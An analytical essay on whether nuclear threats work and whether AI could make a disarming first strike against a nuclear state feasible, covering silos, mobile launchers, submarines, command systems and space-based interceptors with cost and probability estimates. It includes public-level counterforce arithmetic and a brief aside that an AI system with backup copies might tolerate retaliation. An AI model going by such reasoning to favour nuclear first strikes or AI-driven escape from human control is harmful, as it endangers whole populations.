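Officials' silence about using nuclear weapons is evidence of a taboo against it. Sechser and Fuhrmann know of no senior American official who suggested using them against Serbia in 1999, even though the Serbs had rejected NATO's demands. But conventional bombing was enough in that war, so officials had reason not to suggest nuclear weapons even without a taboo.

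Practical calculation would also have been enough to rule out nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Scientists advising the Pentagon estimated in a 1967 study that replacing the conventional bombing of North Vietnam would take about 3,000 small nuclear weapons a year. They also warned that the Viet Cong might get nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union or China, and that large American bases were better nuclear targets than anything the Viet Cong had.

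Ordinary people seem less inhibited about using nuclear weapons than a taboo would suggest. In a survey that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, most Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians but saved 20,000 American soldiers. But leaders, who would have to give the order and live with it, may feel differently.

The two explanations are hard to separate, because a calculating leader has to consider other people's moral reactions. Even a leader with no scruples would expect to lose allies, face sanctions, and see other countries rush to get nuclear weapons. Perkovich considers these international consequences the most important single reason why nuclear threats so rarely work.

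The dispute matters for future weapons. If leaders avoided using nuclear weapons mostly because they were poorly suited to their military aims, they might readily use something just as powerful that killed fewer civilians. If a taboo held them back, they might hesitate to use the new weapon too, although it would not have decades of non-use behind it.

### What threats have obtained

Nuclear powers may still have gained something from threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested this with a data set of 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded that another change its behavior and threatened force if it refused. Some episodes involved several states, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of those pairs. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met all the demands and the challenger did not have to use force.

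Their book also looks at 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, whether or not they involved explicit threats. The last row of the table shows the result, as reported by Perkovich.

| Success rate | Nuclear-armed challengers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 20% | 32% |
| Only the challenger has nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other threats) |
| All threats, after statistical controls | 29% | 41% |
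| Non-nuclear targets only, after statistical controls | 24% | 40% |
| Concessions in territorial disputes | 35% | 36% |

The controls include what was at stake, the balance of conventional forces, and whether the two states had fought before. With these included, the overall difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers is statistically insignificant, so the data are not evidence that having the bomb makes threats either more or less effective. Sechser and Fuhrmann got the same result when they counted warheads and when they relaxed the definition of success. Nuclear-armed challengers were also hardly more likely than non-nuclear ones to back up their threats with a show of force (78 percent against 74 percent).

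Success rates can be misleading, however. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives an example in which strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and each gets its way half the time. Both have the same success rate, but the strong states gain three times as much. If the bomb leads governments to demand more, success rates could fail to show its benefits.

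Sechser and Fuhrmann partly answer this objection. Nuclear-armed challengers were less likely than others (51 percent against 72 percent) to make demands about territory or leadership, which are usually the hardest to win. Many of their failed threats were over things the target could easily have given up. North Korea, for example, would have lost little by releasing the crew of the American spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968. But the data record only the type of demand, so leaving a small island and handing over a province both count as territory.

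Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded only ten times, and Perkovich points out that three of those successes were the same event, when the United States, Britain and France all demanded that Serb forces withdraw heavy weapons from around Sarajevo. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of scholarly reviews of the book, Kyle Beardsley questions whether some findings depend on arbitrary choices, such as which side counts as the challenger in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another objection in the reviews is that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build the bomb, which could bias the comparison.

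Most of these threats had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, found signs of a nuclear threat in only six of the 50 cases that they count in the same data. They made their own list of cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use nuclear weapons. They found ten such threats, of which three plausibly succeeded:

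| Year | Threat | Success? |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States tells Japan to surrender | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union tells Britain and France to leave Suez | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union tells the Western powers to leave West Berlin | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union repeats the demand over West Berlin | No |
| 1962 | United States tells the Soviet Union to remove its missiles from Cuba | Yes |
| 1969 | Soviet Union tells China to return to border talks (June) | No |
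| 1969 | Soviet Union threatens China again (August) | Yes |
| 1969 | United States presses the Soviet Union and North Vietnam to end the war | No |
| 1973 | United States tells Egypt to drop a request for American and Soviet troops | No |
| 2001–02 | India tells Pakistan to stop supporting terrorists | No |

Britain, France and Egypt eventually did what was asked of them, but very likely for other reasons. The Japanese case is debatable too, since the Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days after the Hiroshima bombing.

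Downes and Glaser argue that arsenals predict so little because governments take an opponent's known nuclear weapons into account before a crisis starts. A government that would give in usually avoids the crisis. Those that enter one anyway are determined, so a further threat often fails. A surprise threat is different because the target has not yet allowed for it. Japan did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb until one destroyed Hiroshima.

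In all three successes, the state making the threat had a large nuclear advantage. But the United States had one over Egypt in 1973, and the Soviet Union had one over China in June 1969 as well as in August. The cases are too few to show much more than that a large advantage sometimes helps.

### A rival that could be disarmed

The United States was probably closest to being able to disarm the Soviet Union in the 1950s and early 1960s. It had about ten times as many nuclear weapons, and the few Soviet long-range missiles took hours to prepare for launch. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, American officials planned a surprise attack on the Soviet long-range forces, but President Kennedy did not order it. The officials thought that the attack might well succeed, but that the few weapons it missed could kill millions of Americans.

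The Soviet Union had a similar advantage over China in 1969, when China had perhaps a few dozen warheads and no missile that could reach Moscow. In March, the two countries had fought over a border island. Downes and Glaser recount that in June, Soviet bombers practiced attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, without effect. In August, Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a strike on the facilities themselves. China took this seriously enough to evacuate much of its leadership from Beijing in October, and it agreed to return to the border talks.

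China gave up no land and kept its nuclear weapons, so Sechser and Fuhrmann call the result "feeble". It was a small gain for a superpower threatening to destroy a weak rival's arsenal.

A disarming strike has a strong offensive effect, because whichever side strikes first is much better off. The situation is dangerous for the stronger side too, since the weaker side may fire early if it expects an attack. The strike is also unreliable because nobody can test it beforehand.

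### When both sides can retaliate

In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that armed forces had so far existed mainly to win wars, and that from then on their main purpose would have to be to prevent wars. Later writers, including Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser, developed this into a theory usually called the nuclear revolution.

The argument starts with how nuclear weapons changed the effects of victory. Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so winning the battle protected the winner's people. A nuclear-armed state can lose every battle and still destroy the winner's cities. As long as some of its weapons would survive any attack, its opponent cannot conquer it without suffering unacceptable losses. Jervis compared the result to a world in which defense has a huge advantage, even though neither side can defend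 its cities.

Once both sides can retaliate even after being attacked, extra weapons add little. Suppose each could still destroy the other's 100 largest cities. If one side builds enough warheads to destroy 200, its rival has more to lose, but the rival already stood to lose nearly everything that mattered. The outcome then depends on which side will risk more. That is usually the defender, because people will generally risk more to keep what they have than to take something new. Secure retaliation should therefore favor the status quo.

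The superpowers kept competing even after both could retaliate. By the mid-1980s they had more than 60,000 warheads between them, and both had spent heavily on more accurate missiles and on tracking each other's submarines. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), write that both superpowers understood the benefits of nuclear primacy and that neither was willing to risk falling behind. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites several other works arguing that states have kept trying to make their rivals' weapons easier to destroy.

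Governments sought superiority, but this doesn't prove that it was useful, since governments had misjudged bombers in the 1930s. Lieber and Press do weaken the theory in one respect, though. If a rival is always working on ways to find and destroy a state's weapons, the state has to keep renewing its ability to retaliate.

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) makes the best-known statistical case that nuclear superiority helps states win crises. He treats a crisis between nuclear states as a contest over who will accept a greater risk of nuclear war. A state that would suffer less in such a war can accept more risk, so it should win more often. In his 52 observations from 20 crises, the state with more warheads was more likely to win.

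Opening an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, Glaser argues that Kroenig does not overcome the older case that superiority matters little when both sides can retaliate. Kroenig measures the advantage partly by how many people each side could kill. It is unclear why a leader who expects to lose 50 million people would take much comfort from the enemy losing 100 million.

The statistics are also fragile. In an unpublished reanalysis, *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) point out that the 52 observations are 26 pairs of states counted from both sides, so knowing that the United States won a crisis already tells us that the Soviet Union did not. Kroenig tried to correct for this, but a coding error grouped the observations into 17 clusters instead of 26. His reported p-value (the chance of seeing a relationship at least this strong if superiority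 made no difference) was about 0.003. It rose to 0.04 when Higgins and colleagues fixed the error, and to 0.07 when they also used a better correction for small samples.

A p-value of 0.07 is still weak evidence that superiority helps, but the result also depends on debatable cases. Kroenig's data include France in the Berlin crisis of 1961, when it had tested a bomb but had no usable arsenal. They also include the 1964 rescue of hostages from the Congo as a contest between the United States and the Soviet Union, although the Soviets only complained about it. Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent relationship between winning and being able to retaliate after an attack, which fits the nuclear revolution theory fairly well, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises.

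Kroenig's finding does not directly contradict Sechser and Fuhrmann's, because the two studies measure different things. A state can win a crisis by refusing to change anything, as when the Soviet Union twice demanded that the Western powers leave West Berlin and they stayed. That could count as a victory for the side with more warheads, but it was also a failed threat by a nuclear power. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues more broadly that nuclear crises work in different ways, and that researchers get different answers partly because they choose different cases.

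The Cuban Missile Crisis shows how hard it is to interpret even one case. In 1962 the United States had about 25,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300. The Soviets withdrew their missiles, which seems to support Kroenig. But Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey, and the United States had far stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean. Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* that Kennedy came to see nuclear superiority as useless at the most dangerous moment of the crisis.

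Even if nuclear weapons prevent nuclear war, they do not prevent other kinds of war. When both sides are confident that neither will use nuclear weapons, a smaller war may seem safer. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) found that conventional conflict was substantially more likely when the nuclear balance was more stable. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India fought for weeks to retake them with its army and air force, which it kept on its own side of the line, and neither country's nuclear weapons decided who held the mountains.

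### Scores

| | Breadth | Offensive effect | Decisiveness | Usability | Durability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one side has them | Partly | Unclear | Not with the arsenal of the 1940s; yes with a large one | Rarely | Four years against the Soviet Union | For destruction, not for surrender |
| Both have them, but one could disarm the other | Partly | Yes, for whoever strikes first | Only if almost nothing survives | Doubtful | Until the rival hides or protects its weapons | No |
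| Both can retaliate | No | No | No | For deterrence only | There is no advantage to preserve | Only that both would suffer |

The offensive effect of a monopoly is unclear because sole ownership helps a state defend itself as well as attack.

The decisiveness score is the most surprising in that row. A state with thousands of warheads could end organized resistance in almost any country that has none, and do so faster than was possible with any earlier technology. The United States had too few bombs to do this to the Soviet Union in 1949, and by the time it had enough to do it to North Vietnam, it was unwilling to.

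Against a rival that could be disarmed, nuclear weapons' scores depend most on technology other than the bomb. If a government could locate every enemy missile and submarine at once, its first strike would be much more decisive and more reliable. But it would still have to be sure it had found them all.

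## What it would take to disarm a nuclear-armed state

An attacker can prevent nuclear retaliation by destroying the victim's weapons or stopping the order to fire them, defeat it by shooting down whatever the victim launches, or tolerate it by accepting the damage. An ordinary government will tolerate very little damage to its own cities (an AI system with backup copies might tolerate more), so it has to rely mainly on preventing or defeating retaliation, and a technology that helps with neither is not decisive against a nuclear power.

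Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six requirements for a successful first strike. The attacker must prevent the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and have leaders willing to break the nuclear taboo. Pimpale argues that deterrence has held because meeting these requirements was too expensive, not physically impossible, and that AI could make them affordable by the mid-2030s.

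Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think deterrence will probably survive. They told Rodriguez in November 2025 that AI's power to bring total dominance will stay limited as long as nuclear states can retaliate. Both sides therefore think the outcome depends on whether AI makes a disarming strike possible.

### Why 99 percent may not be enough

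China has about 600 nuclear warheads, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on how AI might overcome deterrence. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave 30.

Even a much better strike would probably miss something. Suppose the victim has 100 launchers, each with one single-warhead missile, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher. The chance that none survives is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. If the attacker also has defenses that stop 90 percent of the surviving missiles, each launcher has a 0.1 percent chance of getting a warhead through, and the chance that no warhead gets through rises to about 90 percent.

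| Chance of destroying each launcher | Nothing gets through, no defenses | Nothing gets through, defenses stop 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 61% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

The victim can lower these figures by building more launchers. With 200 launchers, the 37 percent falls to 13 percent and the 90 percent in the same row falls to 82 percent.

The calculation is misleading because it assumes that the fate of each launcher is independent of the others. When a single error can spare many missiles, the attacker is somewhat more likely to destroy them all, but failure is much worse. Suppose 12 of the 100 missiles are on one submarine, which the attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding and sinking. The average number of surviving missiles is still one, and the chance that none survives rises slightly, to 41 percent. But if the attacker fails to find the submarine, all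 12 of its missiles survive, and there is a 72 percent chance that at least one gets past the defenses.

The defenses can fail in the same way. If a decoy fools one interceptor, it will probably fool the others of the same design.

The 99 percent is also only an estimate, and an error in it affects every target at once. If an attacker thinks it has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher but the true figure is 95 percent, it will expect a better than one-in-three chance of destroying them all when the real chance is less than one in a hundred. It may be unable to discover the mistake beforehand, since it can't test its sensors against a rival's submarines without knowing where they are.

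### Silos

A missile silo never moves, so it is easy to find and relies on concrete and steel for protection. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that better accuracy has removed much of this protection. Their Belfer Center policy brief on the article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance today.

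A standard formula shows why accuracy matters so much. If half of all warheads land within a distance E of the target, and the explosion destroys a silo within a distance R, the chance of destroying it is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/E)²)

To raise P from 9 to 90 percent, R/E has to grow about fivefold. An attacker can do that by landing its warheads about five times closer to their targets. Doing it with bigger bombs would take warheads about 120 times as powerful, because R grows roughly with the cube root of explosive power.

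When each warhead had a 9 percent chance of destroying a silo, an attacker needed about 25 warheads to have a 90 percent chance of destroying one silo. If each warhead has a 90 percent chance, two per silo would leave about two of 200 silos intact, and three would probably leave none. These figures again assume that misses are independent. A flaw in the guidance system could make several warheads miss the same silo, and debris from the first explosion could destroy the warheads behind it.

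Greater accuracy also allows smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks very precise, low-yield warheads could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which he considers within the range of wars that nations are willing to start. That seems optimistic for a strike on a whole arsenal, because naval bases, bomber airfields and command posts are often near cities. But smaller warheads would still weaken one of the reasons leaders have had for not launching such a strike.

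There is little dispute about the physics of destroying silos. An attacker with enough accurate warheads can probably destroy most of them if the missiles are still inside when the warheads arrive.

### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks, which park in known garrisons in peacetime and disperse in a crisis. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition found it extremely hard to locate Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue in the Belfer Center brief that the United States could do better today with improved radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster processing, though they agree that mobile forces are still very hard to find.

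To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must either track it until a warhead arrives or strike the whole area it could have reached. Suppose a satellite photographs a truck-mounted launcher and the attacker immediately fires a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive. At 60 kilometers per hour, the truck could by then be anywhere within 30 kilometers. If each warhead destroys launchers within three kilometers, the attacker would need at least 100 warheads to cover that circle. If the missile took ten minutes, the attacker would need about 11. Fewer would be enough if the truck had to stay on a few roads, and one would be enough if the attacker could track the truck continuously and update the missile's aim in flight.

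Continuously tracking mobile launchers requires a large constellation of radar satellites, which can see at night and through clouds. AI could help search the images, and cheaper satellites would allow smaller gaps between them. The defender can respond with tunnels, nets, jammers and decoys. If nine trucks out of ten are convincing dummies, the attacker needs ten times as many warheads. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* concedes that defenders could build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, so it proposes attacking without warning, while the launchers are still in their garrisons.

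### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and distorts sound. Pimpale suggests finding them with satellites and then following them with underwater drones. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers could detect even stationary submarines, in clear weather and down to about 200 meters.

The laser is the easiest of the three to check against physics. Water absorbs and scatters a fixed share of the light in every meter, and a pulse must travel through 400 meters of water to reach a submarine at a depth of 200 meters and return. About five millionths of the light remains if the water removes 3 percent per meter, and about one billionth remains if it removes 5 percent. These figures exclude losses from light that the hull absorbs or reflects in other directions. A more powerful laser or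 a better detector helps, but a submarine can cancel a large improvement by going a little deeper or moving into murkier water.

An underwater drone avoids this problem by staying close to the submarine, but it has to keep up. The power needed to move through water rises with roughly the cube of speed, so if the submarine doubles its speed, a small drone following it needs about eight times the power and drains its battery much sooner. If the drone loses contact for two hours, a submarine moving at 20 kilometers per hour could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometers. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that bombarding areas of that size would use up a large share of the attacker's warheads, especially if the attacker were China.

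History partly supports Lieber and Press. According to their brief, the United States at times during the Cold War trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. But those submarines were much noisier than American ones, and the Soviet Union is not known to have done the same to the United States. Two critics in *Correspondence* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019) objected that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking American submarines are becoming vulnerable. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) also doubt that intelligence alone would be enough to find submarines, because physics limits how much usable information about a submarine's noise can travel through churning water.

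This disagreement is mainly about physics. Better software can extract a faint signal from heavy noise, but only if the signal reaches the sensor. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a method that works reliably in all weather and at any depth. If one existed, cheap satellites and drones would soon make cost the main obstacle to using it.

### Warning and command

The attacker also has to strike before the victim can fire. Land-based missiles take about half an hour to fly between continents, and a state with warning satellites and radar could launch its own missiles from their silos in that time. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that leaders would need more than 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response, while missiles from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in less than ten.

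Submarines could achieve this by firing their missiles on a low, flat path instead of a high arc. By Pimpale's figures, such a missile could cover 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes. However, the warhead would travel farther through the atmosphere, making it harder to aim, and the attacker needs accuracy as well as speed. The attacker would also have to put its submarines close to the victim's coast, where the victim is most likely to look for them. Even then, the missiles would take more than ten minutes to reach silos deep inside a large country.

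An attacker could also target the systems that detect a strike or transmit the order to retaliate. Pimpale considers it unlikely that an attacker could hack warning systems outright, but thinks AI could find flaws that an attacker could use to confuse or delay them. Goldstein and Salib note that an attacker cannot hack the weapons directly, because they are not connected to networks, but might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders.

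Killing a state's leaders could also delay the order to launch. In the United States, as far as is publicly known, only the president can authorize a launch. The Pentagon intends the first stage of Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, to deter such a "decapitation" strike by 2028, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*.

Nuclear states have prepared for decades for attacks on their leaders and command systems. Each new British prime minister writes sealed orders telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on launch orders even if its leaders were dead. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that an attack on command systems would at best delay retaliation by minutes or hours, which the attacker could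 use to search for the remaining weapons.

Goldstein and Salib suggest that if governments feared a decapitation strike more, they could give more people the authority to launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly cancels the launch. Both make retaliation more certain and an accidental war more likely. Horowitz (2026) similarly expects that nuclear-armed states will be more likely to use AI in dangerous ways, such as letting events escalate at machine speed, if they lack confidence in their ability to retaliate.

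An attack on a state's nuclear command may therefore fail to prevent retaliation even if it destroys every target. The state may have decided years earlier what should happen if its leaders die, and the attacker cannot be sure what that decision was.

### Intercepting what survives

An attacker with missile defense would not need a perfect first strike, so *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* treats missile defense as the part that makes a disarming strike viable.

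A defender can try to stop a long-range missile during three phases of its flight. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the rocket is still burning. It is bright, fragile and fairly slow, and it still carries all its warheads. The warheads then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes before re-entering the atmosphere, where the defender has less than a minute to hit them.

The main American missile defense system has 44 interceptors, which attack warheads while they are coasting. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* puts the chance that each interceptor hits at 55 percent. If the United States fired four at each of 11 incoming warheads, it would have a 96 percent chance of stopping any given warhead and a 63 percent chance of stopping all 11. This assumes that the interceptors fail independently and the warheads come without decoys. In the vacuum of space, a light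 balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so a missile can release many cheap decoys that are difficult to distinguish from warheads.

*Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by the American Physical Society, estimates that the United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defense over more than 65 years. It concludes that no system has yet been shown to work against realistic long-range threats.

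Hitting missiles during the boost phase avoids most decoys, but the interceptor has to be close. Ships, aircraft and ground bases usually can't be close enough to launch sites inside a large country, so the remaining option is to put the interceptors in orbit. The US Air Force set up the first such program in 1961, according to FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026).

A satellite low enough to reach a rising missile cannot stay above one place, so at any moment nearly all the interceptors in orbit are too far away to help. The American Physical Society calculated how many interceptors the United States would need in orbit to have one within reach of each North Korean missile. It compared the Hwasong-15, which burns liquid fuel for nearly five minutes, with the Hwasong-18, which burns solid fuel for just under three.

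| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire at once | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuel | 400 | 500 |
| 10 liquid-fuel | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuel | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuel | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The defender needs four times as many interceptors against a solid-fuel missile as against a liquid-fuel one because there is less time to hit it. An interceptor could fire 65 seconds after a liquid-fuel missile launches and would have to hit it by 285 seconds, which leaves 220 seconds of flight. Against a solid-fuel missile, it has only 120 seconds. In both cases it spends the first 40 seconds accelerating to four kilometers per second, so against the solid-fuel missile it gets roughly half as far and can cover only a quarter of the area.

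These figures favor the defense because they assume that interceptors are perfectly reliable and that Alaska and the northernmost parts of the country's other regions go undefended. The study also covers only North Korea, and it describes Russian and Chinese missiles as likely to be much harder to stop.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a national defense of the kind Trump's order describes would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate* reports that the plan has 7,800 interceptors in orbit, at an average of $22 million each, which could engage just ten missiles at once, with two shots at each. Drag from the upper atmosphere pulls the satellites down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000. CBO judged that Russia or China could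 overwhelm the system with their current forces.

The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion through 2035, but this figure and CBO's are for different systems. A CBO official told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that his office had not estimated the cost of the Pentagon's design, most of which is classified, according to MeriTalk's *Sen King: Golden Dome Scope, Cost Estimate Remains Unclear*. The Pentagon may also leave out the most expensive part, the space-based interceptors. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, told Congress in April that they might not make it into the final design, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

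### Whether AI could make interceptors cheap enough

Pimpale illustrates his argument with numbers that he does not intend as a forecast. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the cost-exchange ratio is 10. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the ratio falls to 0.1.

A defender with interceptors in orbit has to add many of them for each missile that its rival adds, so the illustration's comparison of one interceptor with one missile understates the defender's costs. By the American Physical Society's figures, the defender would need 1,600 more interceptors for each additional solid-fuel missile that the rival can launch together with its others. Even at $100,000 each, those interceptors would cost $160 million, or 160 times as much as Pimpale's missile.

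A first strike greatly improves the ratio for the attacker, who then has to intercept only the missiles that survive. If the strike destroys 99 percent of the rival's missiles, every 100 missiles the rival adds leave the attacker, on average, one more to intercept. The table shows what the attacker would have to spend on interceptors for every dollar its rival spends on missiles. It uses the American Physical Society's estimate of $20 million per missile.

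| Price of one interceptor | No first strike | Strike destroys 95% | Strike destroys 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 million (CBO) | $1,760 | $88 | $18 |
| $2.2 million | $176 | $8.80 | $1.80 |
| $100,000 | $8 | $0.40 | $0.08 |

So a tenfold fall in the interceptors' price would not make them cheaper than the missiles, though it would come close if the first strike were 99 percent effective. A fall to $100,000 would be enough if the strike were at least fairly good. But if the rival could build missiles for $1 million, as in Pimpale's illustration, every figure in the table would be 20 times larger, and none would be below a dollar.

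These ratios leave out the cost of the first strike and of replacing the interceptors every five years. They also use the average number of surviving missiles, while a careful attacker would prepare for the possibility that a whole submarine survives. On the other hand, they assume that the surviving missiles all launch together from one region. If the launches were more than about 200 seconds apart, new interceptors would have moved into position, and the attacker would need far fewer.

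*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* proposes a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. By the American Physical Society's figures, it could handle about 60 solid-fuel missiles launched together if the interceptors fired immediately, or about 28 if someone had 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. By the Congressional Budget Office's figures, it could handle nearly 130. Russia and China each have several hundred long-range missiles, so the constellation could stop what was left after a good first strike but not a full attack.

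At CBO's price, 100,000 interceptors would cost $2.2 trillion, and replacing them every five years would cost $440 billion a year. Pimpale is right that a tenfold price cut could make the system affordable for a superpower, since replacements would then cost $44 billion a year. But a rival could still add missiles more cheaply than the superpower could add interceptors.

A tenfold reduction in cost is conceivable, but it would have to come from the hardware. Cheaper rockets will not provide it, because CBO already assumes a low price for launches, which make up less than 5 percent of the cost of the interceptors. The American Physical Society notes in a study that SpaceX expected to build and launch its Starlink satellites for about $3 million per tonne. At that rate, an interceptor and its supporting equipment, weighing about 0.6 tonnes, would cost less than $2 million. The society also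 notes that no Pentagon program has achieved such savings for a whole system, and that cheap commercial satellites tend to be less reliable.

Estimated interceptor costs have already fallen. *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Defense News, 2025) reports earlier estimates ranging from $264 billion for 1,300 interceptors to $831 billion for 2,000, or about $200 million to $415 million for each interceptor kept in orbit. CBO's 2026 estimate is about $95 million each over 20 years. The comparison is rough because the designs differ, but the drop did not require AI to replace engineers.

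Pimpale's evidence about AI comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on making and launching their products. If AI made all the research, administration and sales free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require AI to cut production costs by about 70 to 80 percent.

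Pimpale replies that much of the production cost is also intellectual work, such as testing, quality control, or the design of parts that a company buys from others. For example, a device that a satellite uses to determine its orientation can cost over $100,000, but its physical components may cost only a few thousand. This is a good point about equipment that companies make in small numbers, but it applies less to fuel, metal, factories and test flights. The two companies were also still developing new rockets, so research probably took a larger share of their spending than it would for a manufacturer making 20,000 identical interceptors a year.

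The dispute over interceptors is thus mostly about cost. AI could change the price of each interceptor but not the number the attacker needs, which is determined by orbital motion.

### Who would adapt faster

Pimpale's timetable is harder to believe than his prices. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could build what it needs for a disarming strike in two to five years. The American Physical Society expects that a space-based defense against North Korea alone would take a decade or more to design and build. Trump promised in 2025 to field Golden Dome in less than three years, but the Pentagon now expects to finish it by 2035.

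Faster design would help, but someone still has to build the factories, test the interceptors and launch them. The American Physical Society's estimates imply that 100,000 interceptors would weigh about 60,000 tonnes. Launching them would take 600 flights of SpaceX's Starship, which is supposed to carry 100 tonnes. SpaceX took more than six years to launch its first 10,000 Starlink satellites, most of them in the second half of that period. Pimpale acknowledges that experiments would eventually limit the pace of research no matter how capable the AI became.

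The victim could respond while the attacker was still building its constellation. One response would be to build more warheads. The Pentagon estimated in 2020 that China had just over 200, and China tripled that number in about five years even without the pressure of a superintelligent rival. The victim could also attack the incomplete constellation with an anti-satellite weapon or a nuclear explosion in space. Either could open a gap, which the victim would need for only a few minutes.

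Pimpale's two main assumptions also conflict. A surprise attack is easiest in peacetime, when the victim's trucks are in their garrisons and most of its submarines are in port. But a rival that sees 100,000 interceptors going into orbit is unlikely to leave its trucks in garrison and its submarines in port. Pimpale suggests the attacker could disguise a weapon in orbit as something harmless, such as a data center. That might work for a few satellites, but a disguise for 100,000 would have to fool the rival's intelligence services for years.

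Critics of the idea that AI could end deterrence rely heavily on such countermeasures. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests decoys, more warheads, and other delivery methods, such as stealth bombers, torpedoes, or bombs smuggled into the attacker's country in advance. The American Physical Society adds cruise missiles, short-range missiles fired from ships, and warheads that travel partway around the Earth in orbit. An attacker with a perfect shield against ordinary missiles would still have to stop all these other weapons.

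Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weak state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a large hidden stockpile on its own territory. This is the most extreme countermeasure, and a missile shield would be useless against it because the weapons would not have to be delivered. But the state would be threatening to destroy itself along with everyone else, so a rival might not believe it.

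Pimpale accepts that a threatened state could protect itself in the short term by building more silos, submarines and launchers. He thinks the attacker would win in the long term because it could use AI to overcome each countermeasure faster and more cheaply than the victim could invent the next one. The disagreement is mainly about how long countermeasures would keep working. That depends on how far behind the victim is in AI and on whether it needs clever engineering or only simple construction, such as tunnels and dummy launchers, which doesn't require advanced AI.

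A short lead would probably not be enough. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months and says it could easily reverse. If the attacker makes its interceptors cheaper and a rival can make its missiles cheaper seven months later, the attacker loses most of its cost advantage long before it can finish building its interceptors. Pimpale thinks leads may grow once countries guard their AI research more closely and use AI to speed it up.

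Even a vulnerable arsenal may deter an attack, because a small chance of retaliation can be enough. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* calls this the optimistic view in the debate among strategists. The Soviet arsenal may have deterred an attack in this way in 1961. An attacker may also face more than one nuclear power. China would have to take account of Britain and France before striking the United States, because both have promised to defend it and each keeps a missile submarine at sea.

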